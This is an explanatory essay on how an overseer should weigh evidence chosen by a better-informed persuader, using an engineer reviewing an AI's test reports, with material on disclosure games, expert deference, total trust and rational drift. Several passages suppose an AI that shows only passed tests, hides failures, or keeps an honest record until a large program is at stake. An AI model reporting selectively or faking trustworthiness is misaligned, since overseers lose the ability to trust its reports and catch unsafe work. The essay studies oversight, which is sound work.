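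Good's theorem covers evidence selected by a hostile persuader, as long as the overseer knows how the persuader selected it. Suppose the AI will always find a passed test to show the engineer. If she knows this, she learns nothing from the pass, holds the program back and loses nothing. If she thinks she is seeing the result of a single test, she releases every program, safe or not. She expects to gain $125,000 by listening to the AI, but loses $250,000 on average.

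### Five passes out of ten

How much an overseer should discount selected evidence depends on how the AI selected it. Suppose the AI runs ten independent tests on a program. A safe program passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The engineer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the program is safe, and the AI shows her five passes.

A naive reader treats the five passes as if they were the only tests. Each one is 1.8 times as likely if the program is safe, so together they favour safety by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, and her credence rises to 95%. A better-informed reader knows that the AI runs ten tests and shows five passes whenever it has five to show. She has to ask how often that happens. A safe program passes at least five tests out of ten practically always, and an unsafe one does so 62% of the time. The evidence favours safety by only 1.6 to 1, and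 her credence rises to 62%. (The two figures of 62% match by coincidence.)

The naive reader believes an unsafe program would produce this report about 3% of the time, but the true rate is 62%. Anyone who knew the AI's policy could predict before the tests that she would probably end up with a credence of 95%. Her expected credence after the report no longer equals her prior, except when calculated from her own mistaken probabilities.

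Other policies lead to very different conclusions from the same five passes.

| How the AI chose the five passes | Correct credence that the program is safe |
|---|---|
| It picked five tests in advance and would have reported any failures | 95% |
| It ran ten tests and shows five passes whenever it has them | 62% |
| It ran twenty tests and shows five passes whenever it has them | 50% |
| It ran ten tests and shows every pass | 0.6% |

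In the last row, the engineer can work out that the program failed the other five tests, which a safe program would almost never do. The AI shows her the same five true results each time, but she should be almost sure the program is safe or almost sure it is unsafe, depending on what the AI left out.

### Reading silence

An overseer can sometimes make a persuader reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever he leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and he earns more the more the buyer purchases. If the buyer treats missing data as bad news, a salesman with good data has reason to show them. Silence then suggests that the data are mediocre at best, so a salesman with mediocre data shows them too, to avoid being taken for someone with worse.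 The same reasoning applies to progressively worse data, until only a salesman with the worst data gains nothing by showing them, because the buyer already assumes the worst.

Milgrom's proof uses the same averaging as the martingale property. The salesman could always show everything, so the report he chooses never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. A rational buyer's average estimate must also be the same after the reports as after the full data, since both averages equal her initial estimate. The reports therefore can't leave her with a higher estimate than the full data would, because no lower estimates would offset it in the average. In equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to her decision.

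This works only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. In Milgrom's model, she can even verify the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows. The model doesn't cover the case where she cannot check how much data he has. In the testing example, suppose that the AI shows every pass but the engineer thinks it equally likely that it ran five tests or ten. If it shows five passes, it may have run five tests and hidden nothing, or run ten and hidden five failures. Her correct credence is then 68%. Because she cannot tell the two cases apart, she trusts an AI that is hiding five failures far more than she should. She also trusts the honest AI too little, since its perfect record would justify a credence of 95%.

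Limited attention weakens the inference too. When the buyer can take in only some of the data, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable items he has. The buyer then assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he showed. The second row of the table applies this to pass-or-fail tests. The engineer can read only five results, so the AI will show her five passes if it can, and she learns little from the absence of the rest. If the AI can choose those five from twenty results, she learns almost nothing about whether the program is safe, though she has not been misled.

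The engineer also has to know what the persuader wants. A buyer can assume that a salesman wants to sell more. If the engineer doesn't know whether the AI wants to release the program or keep working on it, she cannot tell whether a missing result is more likely to be a failure or a pass.

### Rival persuaders

A second source can make up for an overseer's lack of scepticism or knowledge. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) tested the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision maker may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and knows both what information there is to ask for and what the parties want. If she lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication when the parties'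 interests are sufficiently opposed. In some other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

In later work on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. All the information comes out if at least one party would like the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose the bank hires a second AI and rewards it for every fault it reports. If the program fails three tests, the second AI has a reason to tell the engineer, and she can read its report without having to work out what the first AI's silence meant.

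The condition fails when both AIs gain from release, as they might if the same people trained them on the same kind of approval. It also fails when neither AI has found the fault and so neither can reveal it, as with the ten AI systems that all tested payments one at a time.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that rivals need not be exact opposites. It considers a doctor consulting several medical AIs, each of which wants good treatment but also favours its own sponsor's drugs. No single AI shares her aims, but if every relevant company sponsors one, the biases cancel and the AIs' aims average out to hers. When the aims balance in this way, and a perfectly aligned AI could have shown her the best treatment, she does just as well in any equilibrium among the biased AIs. The general requirement is that her aims be close to some weighted combination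 of theirs.

No such weighting can remove a bias that all the AIs share. If every medical AI favours drugs over surgery, adding more of them does not help the doctor. Collina and colleagues did find some evidence that the condition can hold approximately. On a wide range of public opinion questions, a weighted mixture of language models' answers matched human answers better than any single model did. This result is encouraging about differences of opinion, but it is weaker evidence about systems that all benefit from the overseer's approval, because they share an interest in what she decides.

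### What the overseer must already have

The limits above protect an overseer only if her credences are sensible before the persuader begins. The 1-in-81 figure applies if she starts at 0.1. An evaluator who takes the system's competence for granted might start at 0.8, and then the chance of a false claim getting her to 0.9 can be as high as 4 in 9.

Her prior must also cover the ways in which a claim could be false. Savage describes someone who wants to know whether an unknown quantity is positive or negative and is confident that it is not close to zero. If it is very slightly negative, a determined persuader is almost sure to convince this person that it is positive, using honest data and concealing none of it. Savage did not consider this an objection, because the person had thought such a value very unlikely, so by their own reckoning their overall chance of being fooled was still small.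 But that small chance does not help the bank if its program is one of the unlikely cases. If the engineer assumes that unsafe programs fail half their tests, and this one fails one test in ten thousand, it will pass the first seven tests more than 99.9% of the time and she will be convinced that it is safe.

*When Several Bayesians Agree* examines when an investigator could design an experiment certain to move a credence in a chosen direction, and the 2022 online version also covers an onlooker with a different prior. If there are only two hypotheses, and a colleague agrees with the engineer about how often each would produce each report, he can accept her 1-in-81 limit even if he is far more doubtful about the claim, because the limit depends only on how often such strong evidence would appear if the claim were false. If he suspects a fault that the tests rarely catch, he has no reason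 to accept the limit.

She also needs a correct model of the persuader, though she can be uncertain about which policy it follows. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the AI picked five tests in advance or is showing her the best five out of ten. Five passes should then take her to 71%, and her credences still average out properly if those are the right two possibilities and she has weighted them sensibly. She is in danger when the AI follows a policy she has not considered or has treated as far too unlikely. If most of what she knows about the AI's habits comes from the AI, it may be able to influence these judgments too.

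The calculations also assume unlimited computing power. The 62% took only a short sum over ten tests, but for a real system the engineer would have to work out what an AI that knows far more than she does would have shown her in every situation it might have been in. She would also have to see at once everything that follows from what she already knows. No real reasoner can do this, which is why even a true proof can change someone's mind. Finally, she must be certain what she has learned and what credence it supports, because with ambiguous evidence a series of sensible-looking updates can drift in a direction she could have predicted.

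## When it is rational to rely on an adviser who knows more

If the engineer at the bank refused to believe anything she had not checked herself, she would never release the program, and she could not believe her doctor either. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this kind of independence makes people less rational. Nobody has the time or talent to gather the evidence for everything they need to know, so a person who insisted on doing so would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

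Hardwig thinks a layman can have good reasons to believe a claim simply because he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. The layman's own reasons concern the expert's training and research, and he may be unable to understand the evidence. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent some fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of photographs for 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

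Hardwig concludes that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone he accepts as an expert. If the expert rejects his objection, the layman may have to accept that it is a bad one even though it still seems good to him. A persuader could exploit this rule, but Hardwig makes an exception for experts who are lying, have a stake in the outcome or are covering for their peers. The engineer has some reason to invoke the exception, because training on human approval gives an AI something like a stake in her verdict. What she should do next is less clear, because Hardwig thinks that a layman who asks the right questions will expose only the more obvious quacks.

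### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that she would rely on. He asks whether she can have good grounds for believing one of them without becoming an expert herself. She might consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their past records. A persuader who knows what novices look for can fake some of these more easily than others.

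Skill in argument is probably the easiest sign of expertise to fake. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but she can notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of who knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses sound well informed whether or not they are. An AI that can reply fluently to anything would do well on both measures even when it was wrong.

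Agreement is just as easy to fake if the persuader controls the people or systems who agree. Suppose an adviser who is right about 80% of programs tells the engineer that this one is safe. Her credence rises from 50% to 80%. If a second, equally good and independent adviser agrees, it rises to 94%. But if the second adviser repeats whatever the first believes, it should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds weight only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. If the second agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong, her credence rises to 86%.

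A hundred copies of one AI may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The copies of Claude that reviewed Sumner's translation of Bun were somewhat independent, but they could still have shared blind spots from their training. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, so they have the same weakness.

A persuader can hide its interests unless the overseer knows how its developers rewarded it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps only when the experts' interests differ. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what novices should think when every expert may be biased or have different goals from the novices', which he suggests is the usual situation.

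Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A novice can also see whether a mechanic's repair got the car running. Someone who keeps giving correct answers to questions with thousands of possible answers is unlikely to be guessing.

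A good record is hard to fake because the world supplies the results, but a persuader can build one on purpose. The AI that reports honestly on small programs while it waits for the large one has the same record as an honest AI, so the engineer can't use the record to tell which she has. The record shows that the AI can give right answers, but not that it will when it matters. Novices often can't get hold of an adviser's record anyway, as Goldman concedes about jurors. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that novices' efforts to assess experts will reliably give them a better justified judgement.

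### Whether to set one's own reasons aside

Suppose the engineer has decided that the AI is a better judge of programs than she is, but something in the code still worries her. Baril, in a review of Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), explains that for Zagzebski, an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons and is "not simply added to them". A person can treat someone, or even a thermometer, as an authority only if she judges that deferring is more likely than her own thinking to give her beliefs that survive her conscientious reflection.

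The rival view is that an authority's word is one more piece of evidence, though often a very strong one. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of programs and the engineer about 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. The AI judges a program safe and the engineer judges it unsafe. Her credence that the program is safe should be 90% if the AI's word replaces her own reasons, but 79% if she adds it to them. If both had judged it safe, adding the AI's word to her reasons would have raised her credence to 95%.

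She should side with the AI on either view. When they disagree, she is right only 21% of the time, so she would make more mistakes by overruling the AI whenever her doubts felt strong than if she never overruled it. This is the best argument for replacement. But if the bank required a credence of 85% to release the program, her doubts would block it only if she still counted them, so by setting her own reasons aside she would give up the check that the bank hired her to provide.

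Adding can also go wrong. If the AI has already examined the code that worries her and allowed for the problem, she counts the same evidence twice by adding her worry to its verdict. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that neither adding nor replacing is right as a general policy. Baril also questions whether Zagzebski's test always favours deference, since some people may live most harmoniously with their moral and religious beliefs if they have worked them out for themselves.

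C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), describes a stronger kind of trust, in which we rely on something and stop asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope this way, and many people trust search engines and online calendars this way. Nguyen thinks people need such trust because their minds are limited, but that it leaves them very vulnerable. The engineer probably trusts the software that translates her code for the machine in this way. If she came to trust the AI in the same way, she would stop examining its evidence, so it would no longer have to choose that evidence carefully.

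### Experts and future selves

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a formal account of deference that separates an adviser's information from her judgement, meaning how well she responds to the information she has. Let P be a person's own credences and P′ the adviser's. To treat the adviser as an *expert* is to satisfy

P(*H* | the adviser has P′) = P′(*H*)

for every claim *H* on the subject. If the weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, so does the person who defers to her. Now suppose that this person has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, says 5%. He should not adopt her 5%, but he can still use her judgement by asking what she would say if she knew. Elga calls this treating her as a *guru*:

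P(*H* | the adviser has P′) = P′(*H* | *X*),

where *X* is the information that she lacks.

Elga applies the same rule to a person's future self. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. He should believe what his future self would believe if given his present memories, so he should not start doubting today that he had sushi. Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive. His judgement will be bad then, so he should not treat his midnight self as a guru. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, we should conclude that she was crazy, and someone who learned that they would come to believe it themselves should conclude the same about their future self.

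The engineer might wonder whether to defer now to the opinion she will have after a week with the AI. She will have more information by then, but the AI will have chosen it. If she expects to allow correctly for how the AI chose it, Good's theorem on free evidence implies that she should expect to decide at least as well then as now. But her future self may be more like Bob if she expects to lose track of what the AI left out.

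### Total trust

Elga's rule for experts fails when an adviser is unsure of its own opinion. Suppose an honest AI examines the payment program. Its credence that the program is safe will be 0.9 if the program is safe and 0.2 if it is not. The AI cannot tell exactly how confident it is, so it can't use this pattern to work out whether the program is safe. The engineer knows the pattern and starts with a credence of 0.5, so learning that the AI's credence was 0.9 would make her certain that the program was safe. She would therefore be wrong to adopt 0.9 herself, although the AI is clearly worth listening to.

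Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, use this pair of credences as an example and propose a rule that handles it. Let *X* be any uncertain quantity, such as the bank's profit, and write E(*X*) for the AI's estimate of it and Eπ(*X*) for the engineer's. She *totally trusts* the AI if, for every *X* and every number *t*,

Eπ(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

In other words, if she learned only that the AI's estimate was at least *t*, her own would also be at least *t*. To apply this to a claim, let *X* be 1 if the program is safe and 0 if it isn't, so an estimate of *X* is a credence that the program is safe. If she learns that the AI's credence is at least 0.9, hers becomes 1, which satisfies the rule. If she learns only that it is at least 0.2, she learns nothing new and her credence stays at 0.5, which also satisfies the rule.

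Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to the value of evidence. The overseer totally trusts the AI exactly when, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well using the AI's credences as using her own. To prove one direction, suppose total trust fails, so that for some *X* her estimate would be below *t* if she learned that the AI's was at least *t*. Now suppose she faces a choice between *X* and a fixed sum very slightly below *t*. The AI will choose *X* whenever its estimate is at least *t*, but given that its estimate is that high, she expects the fixed sum to be worth more. She therefore expects to do better by taking the fixed sum herself in those cases.

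With the bank's payoffs from earlier ($1 million gained or $1.5 million lost), releasing a program is worthwhile if the engineer's credence that it is safe is above 0.6. The AI would release the program if it was safe and hold it back if it wasn't. The AI's judgement is worth $500,000 to the engineer, who would have held back every program.

The AI's credence averages 0.55 across the two cases, while hers is 0.5. The martingale property fails because the AI is not certain of its own credence, but she should still be glad to hand over the decision. Suppose instead that an AI's credence were 0.2 when the program is safe and 0.8 when it is unsafe. Its average would be exactly 0.5, but it would hold back every safe program and release every unsafe one, for an expected loss of $750,000. Comparing an adviser's average credence with one's own is therefore a poor way to decide whether to trust the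 adviser.

Trusting an adviser on every yes-or-no question is not enough to make it rational to let the adviser decide, either. Dorst and colleagues found an example with three possible states of the world in which a person should trust the adviser on all such questions, including conditional ones. A bet pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The adviser would accept the bet whatever its credences turned out to be. The person's credences in the three states are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26 by letting the adviser choose.

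The rule can be limited to one subject, just as people may trust a forecaster only about the weather. The engineer could trust the AI about how the code behaves and still decide for herself whether to release it. But total trust describes how her own opinions fit together, so someone who is badly wrong about a con man can totally trust him. It also concerns what the adviser believes, and a persuader can choose what to report.

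### Discounting a source that may lie

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show how a Bayesian can take a report seriously without fully trusting its source. Let σ(*s* | *ω*) be the probability that an honest source would send report *s* if the true state were *ω*, and ρ(*s* | *ω*) the probability that some other source would send it. If the listener's trust is τ, a number between 0 and 1, she applies Bayes' rule as though the probability of the report were

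τσ(*s* | *ω*) + (1 − τ)ρ(*s* | *ω*).

They give the example of a text message asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 if he needs money and 1/3 if he doesn't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. A scammer always asks. In both cases a genuine message is twice as likely if the sender needs money, so a completely trusting person who starts out 50% confident that the sender is in need should end up 67% confident. If she instead gives scams a weight of 0.001, her confidence is still 67% for the relative but only 52% for the acquaintance. Genuine requests from acquaintances are so rare that even a slight suspicion of a scam removes most of the message's value as evidence.

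The same formula limits how much the engineer can learn from the AI's reports. Suppose she is 80% sure that it reports tests honestly, and thinks that otherwise it would report a pass every time. If unsafe programs pass each test half the time, as before, one reported pass raises her confidence that the program is safe from 50% to 62.5%, and seven raise it to 83%. Even an endless series of passes could not raise it above 1/1.2, or 83.3%, because a dishonest AI would report the same series about an unsafe program. To be 99% sure, she must first reduce her suspicion of the AI to about 1%, which requires evidence from another source. Perfect results also make her more suspicious of the AI, and after seven passes her confidence that it is honest has fallen from 80% to 67%.

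This protection depends on her considering the right kind of dishonesty. If the only dishonest AI she considers is one that reports passes at random, a long run of passes will seem to rule out dishonesty, and she will become nearly certain that the program is safe.

### An overseer who already knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Paul Christiano considers an alternative to trusting a better-informed system. The overseer could get help, perhaps from a large team of people and AI assistants, until it already understands whatever the system understands and the system can't hide anything useful from it.

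Christiano accepts any reasonable method of deciding what a system "believes". One method is to ask it questions. Another is to watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer which positions it must consider strong. The overseer has to match the beliefs that any of these methods would reveal, so a system gains no advantage by not answering questions. Christiano does not define "reasonable" precisely, but he wants to exclude methods in which the interpreter does the hard work and credits the system with the result.

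*Epistemic domination* compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a judge. Let E be the judge's estimates, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the system's. From the judge's standpoint, E₁ dominates E₂ if

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Whatever the judge learns about what the overseer and the system believe, her estimate of *X* should equal the estimate she then expects the overseer to have. Suppose she learns that the overseer's team gives the payment program a 30% chance of losing money, while the AI's behaviour implies a chance of 2%. If the team dominates the AI, her own estimate should be 30%. A method of answering questions has *ascription universality* if, for every system, a version of the method scaled to that system dominates it.

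Christiano illustrates the aim with a system that proposes a computer design containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take over the machine. If the backdoor would work, an overseer who dominates the system will know about it. The system might instead try to exploit a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as excessive optimism about some kinds of project. Christiano replies that the overseer will know about the flaw too, so if she keeps reasoning the same way, she in some sense endorses it. This reply is less convincing for real people, who can know they have a bias and still be unable to get rid of it.

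Christiano thinks none of his practical proposals is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. Systems that work for reasons nobody can explain are a particular difficulty. If a computer search finds a program that labels images accurately, the program probably relies on something real, and the overseer has to understand what that is.

Domination also depends on who is judging, since the overseer only has to be better informed in the judge's opinion. Christiano says that requiring her to be better informed in fact is unachievable, because a system can always make an assumption that looks silly and turns out to be right. But even this weaker condition can fail when people must work with limited information. Christiano expects people to behave badly if they can receive arbitrarily complex inputs, so he would restrict what each member of the team sees. This cuts them off from some of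 what they know, so a fully informed judge would no longer consider the team better informed. The assessment would have to come from a judge who knows less.

A reader of the post objected that there is no reason to trust such a poorly informed perspective over one's own. A judge who knows too little might expect no trick because she could not recognise one. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy if someone convinces you that, knowing little chemistry, you would expect an AI to produce good outcomes. In his view, the AI might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen, but overall you should not expect a safety problem. He also agreed that a good definition would not force anyone to argue in this roundabout way, and expected to replace this one.

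His reply is reasonable if the AI's plans have nothing to do with the gaps in the judge's knowledge. Training on approval can connect the two, because it removes the plans she can see are harmful and leaves the harmful ones she can't recognise. Christiano answers this by applying the requirement to the whole process, including the search that produced the plan. A judge who knows no chemistry can still know that a search for plans she likes will favour those whose dangers she cannot recognise. If she takes this into account, she may not expect a good outcome in the first place. Not knowing chemistry is therefore less dangerous for her than not knowing how the AI came to propose its plan.

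## How steps that each seem like improvements can lead to a predictable conclusion

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most Oxford students thought that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, and most Harvard students did not. Cohen had no opinion on the question. He chose Oxford, which gave him no evidence about who was right, but he could now predict which side he would come to favour.

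By the martingale property, a standard Bayesian can't expect his opinion to shift in a particular direction, because he would have adjusted it already. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that the standard Bayesian picture may be at fault, rather than people like Cohen. If he is right, an overseer could approve every step of a process because each step is likely to make her more accurate, and still be able to predict that the process will lead her to a particular conclusion, whether or not it is true.

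Bayesians already had explanations of why people's opinions move apart. For example, two people who trust different sources can disagree more after seeing the same report. Unlike Cohen, though, neither of them could have predicted which way their opinion would move, because a different report would have pushed it the other way.

### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Evidence is *ambiguous* when it leaves a rational person unsure what credence it supports. If the engineer at the bank searches the payment program for a fault and finds one, she knows what to think, but if she finds nothing, she may wonder whether she missed something obvious.

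Ambiguous evidence is different from weak evidence. Suppose a coin toss decides between an urn with one black and one red marble and an urn with two red marbles, and someone draws a red marble from the chosen urn. The draw is weak evidence for the second urn, but it is clear how much it should count, since the right credence in the second urn is exactly 2/3.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. An imaginary player called Haley sees a string of letters with some missing, such as P-A-ET, and has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits, as "planet" does here. If a fair coin lands heads, she gets a string that a word fits, and if it lands tails, she gets one that no word fits. She knows this, so she starts with a credence of 0.5 that there is a word. She also knows that she finds the word half the time when there is one, and never finds one when there isn't.

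On the standard calculation, all she learns is whether she found a word. She finds one with probability 1/4, and her credence goes to 1. Otherwise her credence is

(1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3,

because there is a word she missed in a quarter of all cases, out of the three quarters in which she finds nothing. Her average later credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as the martingale property requires.

Dorst thinks this leaves something out. Someone who has failed to complete -E-RT and then hears "heart" often feels she should have seen it. She knew the word, and the string may have looked completable. He therefore supposes that Haley's rational credence responds to whether the string is "word-like", even though she can't tell for certain. In his simplest model, a string is word-like exactly when a word fits.

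| What happens | Chance | Standard credence in a word | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word fits | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word fits, but Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Haley finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, or about 0.58 |

If Haley finds nothing, she can't tell whether she is in the first row or the second, so she doesn't know whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. If she is in the second row, her credence that a word fits is 2/3, and so is her credence that 2/3 is the right credence to have. She gives the remaining 1/3 to there being no word that fits and her credence needing to be 1/3 instead.

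She still has good reason to do the search. Dorst's update gives the same credence as the standard one in two rows and a more accurate one in the third. The average squared distance between her credence and the truth falls from 0.25 to 0.167 with the standard update and to 0.083 with Dorst's. Yet she can expect Dorst's update to raise her credence, because it rises by 0.33 on average when there is a word and falls by only 0.17 when there is none.

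### When approval and drift can go together

Dorst proves that this combination is possible because evidence can be ambiguous. Let P(*q*) be the rational credence in a claim *q* before the evidence arrives and P̃(*q*) the rational credence afterwards. P *values* P̃ if someone with credences P would be content to base every decision on P̃. This condition is the value of evidence, and Dorst treats an update as potentially rational exactly when it holds. The evidence is unambiguous if someone with the later credences would always be certain that those credences are the rational ones.

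His Theorem 3.1 covers unambiguous evidence. In that case,

P values P̃ if and only if P(*q*) = E[P̃(*q*)] for every claim *q*,

where E is the average according to P. So if Haley were always sure how to interpret her evidence, she could not both approve of an update and expect it to move her in a particular direction.

By Theorem 3.2, if some set of starting credences values P̃ and leaves open that the evidence will be ambiguous, then infinitely many sets of starting credences P value P̃ even though P(*q*) ≠ E[P̃(*q*)] for some claim *q*. Haley, like the honest AI, cannot tell exactly how confident she is. If she knew that her rational credence was 1/3, she would know that no word fits.

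Ambiguity alone does not let a persuader take an overseer anywhere he likes. If she values her later credences, she also totally trusts them, and it follows that

P(P̃(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≤ P(*q*)/*t*.

An ideal Bayesian with unambiguous evidence faces the same limit, and adding more steps doesn't loosen it. Dorst proves that if, given her first credences, she values moving to her second, and given her second, she values moving to her third, then given her first, she values moving to her third.

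### A hundred puzzles

To get a large and predictable change of mind, Dorst has to weaken the condition. He justifies this by pointing out that people forget things. If Haley is certain of something now and might forget it, she cannot fully value her future credences, because she would do better to use her present ones for any decision that depends on it. Yet it would be harsh to call her irrational for forgetting what she ate last Tuesday. Dorst therefore requires only that she value her later credences with respect to the most detailed question *Q* that she should care about. This means she must expect them to do at least as well as her present ones on every decision whose outcome depends only on the answer to *Q*.

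Suppose Haley does a long series of puzzles, each with its own coin, and *Q* is the question of how each one went: no word fitted, she missed the word, or she found it. After each puzzle she forgets the letters but keeps her credences about *Q*. If her credence was 2/3 and she wondered whether it should have been 1/3, she can no longer check the letters to decide. Dorst argues that 2/3 is now the right credence for her to keep. Forgetting has settled her doubt without giving her any new information about whether there was a word.

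Let *h* be the claim that more than half of the *n* coins landed heads. Let H₀ be Haley's rational credences at the start and Hₙ her rational credences after *n* puzzles, once she has forgotten all the strings. Theorem 5.1 states that as *n* grows,

H₀(*h*) ≈ 1/2, but H₀(Hₙ(*h*) ≈ 1) ≈ 1.

At the start, she is undecided about *h* but almost certain that she will become almost certain of it. Each puzzle meets the full value condition when she reaches it, and each act of forgetting meets the condition for *Q*.

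With a hundred coins, her credence that more than half landed heads starts at 46%. In a typical series she finds 25 words, misses 25 and sees 50 strings with no answer, so her best estimate of the number of heads is

25 × 1 + 25 × 2/3 + 50 × 1/3 ≈ 58.

She is then about 97% confident that most of the coins landed heads. If only 45 had landed heads, she would typically still be about 90% confident. Before starting, she can put her chance of reaching 90% confidence at roughly 80%, while someone who fully valued the whole series could put theirs at no more than 51%. She has become more accurate about the individual coins but much less accurate about the total.

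Haley goes through with every puzzle even though she could see all this coming. Before the first puzzle, she would agree to do one but not two, because for some decisions two pieces of ambiguous evidence would leave her worse off than one. After the first puzzle, she still doesn't want the second. Then she forgets the letters, her doubt about the first puzzle disappears, and the second looks like an improvement. The same thing happens before each later puzzle.

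She can approve of each step without approving of the whole series, because *Q* covers how the puzzles went but not which credences were rational for her at each stage. Once she has forgotten the strings, she could not work out those credences even from the answer to *Q*. Her judgement that the next puzzle will help is therefore not a judgement about *Q*, and her earlier self need not share it. Dorst conjectures that the drift would be impossible if each step also had to be valuable with respect to which credences are rational. He does not think the drift is irrational, since a person who cares only about *Q* can hardly be blamed for taking steps she expects to improve her answers to it.

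That defence is less convincing for an overseer. Her job is to judge a claim without being steered, so she has a reason to care whether her earlier credences were rational. The model also becomes harder to believe as the series gets longer. After 10,000 puzzles, Haley would estimate that about 5,800 fair coins had landed heads, which practically never happens. Dorst replies that Haley can't correct this, because she doesn't know which of her credences are too high and expects that lowering any one of them would make her less accurate about that coin. But a person who remembered that the coins were fair would surely suspect their method long before the 10,000th puzzle.

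### What happened when people did the puzzles

Dorst tested whether real people drift in this way. He recruited 250 English speakers through Prolific, a website for online studies, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw evidence about four coin tosses and gave a confidence level for each toss.

One group did word puzzles, two with an answer and two without. For half of this group, a puzzle had an answer if the coin landed heads, and for the other half, if it landed tails. A second group saw marbles drawn from urns. For half of them, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed heads, and no black marble if it landed tails. The other half had the reverse. A black marble showed how the coin had landed, as finding a word did, and any other marble was weak but unambiguous evidence. Dorst included the urns to check whether people drift simply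 because they react too little to weak evidence.

| Average confidence in heads afterwards | Strong evidence possible if heads | Strong evidence possible if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% |

The two halves of the puzzle group ended up 21 percentage points apart, compared with about 6 for the marble group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these gaps was 7 to 23 points. Dorst's explanation also predicts that people will learn more from puzzles that have an answer, and they did. Average confidence moved well towards the truth when a word fitted, but stayed close to 50% when none did.

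The experiment gave less support to the assumption that separates Dorst's model from the standard one. If people respond to word-likeness, those who miss a word should be more confident that one exists than those whose string has no answer. Among people who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% for strings with an answer and 39% for strings without, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people who claimed to have found a word were not very confident that one existed, so Dorst reran the analysis, counting only those who were 100% confident as having found one. The gap among everyone else grew to 52% against 45% and was statistically significant. He had not planned this analysis, however. It may also have put some people who really had found a word among those who had not, which would produce such a gap even if people did not respond to word-likeness.

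The results therefore show that people can drift in a direction the experimenter predicts, but not that the drift was rational or that the participants could have predicted it themselves. People might react too little to finding no word because they cannot easily estimate how often they miss one, whereas the contents of an urn are easy to reason about.

### Looking for flaws

Dorst thinks that searching for flaws in studies and arguments about politics gives people evidence with the same structure as the evidence from word puzzles. A reader who finds a flaw knows how to react, but one who doesn't may wonder whether she has missed it.

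In one of his examples, a person is 25% confident that guns increase safety and examines a study that supports the claim. She thinks there is an even chance that the study has a flaw. If it does, the claim is 20% likely, and if it doesn't, 30%. With the numbers from the word puzzle, her expected confidence after looking for a flaw is 24.2%. The expected shift from one study is tiny, but it is always downward if she only examines studies that support the claim.

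Psychologists call this tendency to favour existing beliefs confirmation bias, and usually consider it irrational. Dorst simulated people who only wanted to be accurate to see whether they might show it too. Two groups started 50% confident in a claim and repeatedly chose which of two studies to examine, always picking the one they expected to teach them more. The groups differed only in which studies' flaws they were good at finding. If a study had a flaw, the first group had a 60–90% chance of finding it when the study opposed the claim and a 10–40% chance when the study supported it. The second group's chances were the reverse. On average, the first group ended up 60% confident in the claim and the second 39%.

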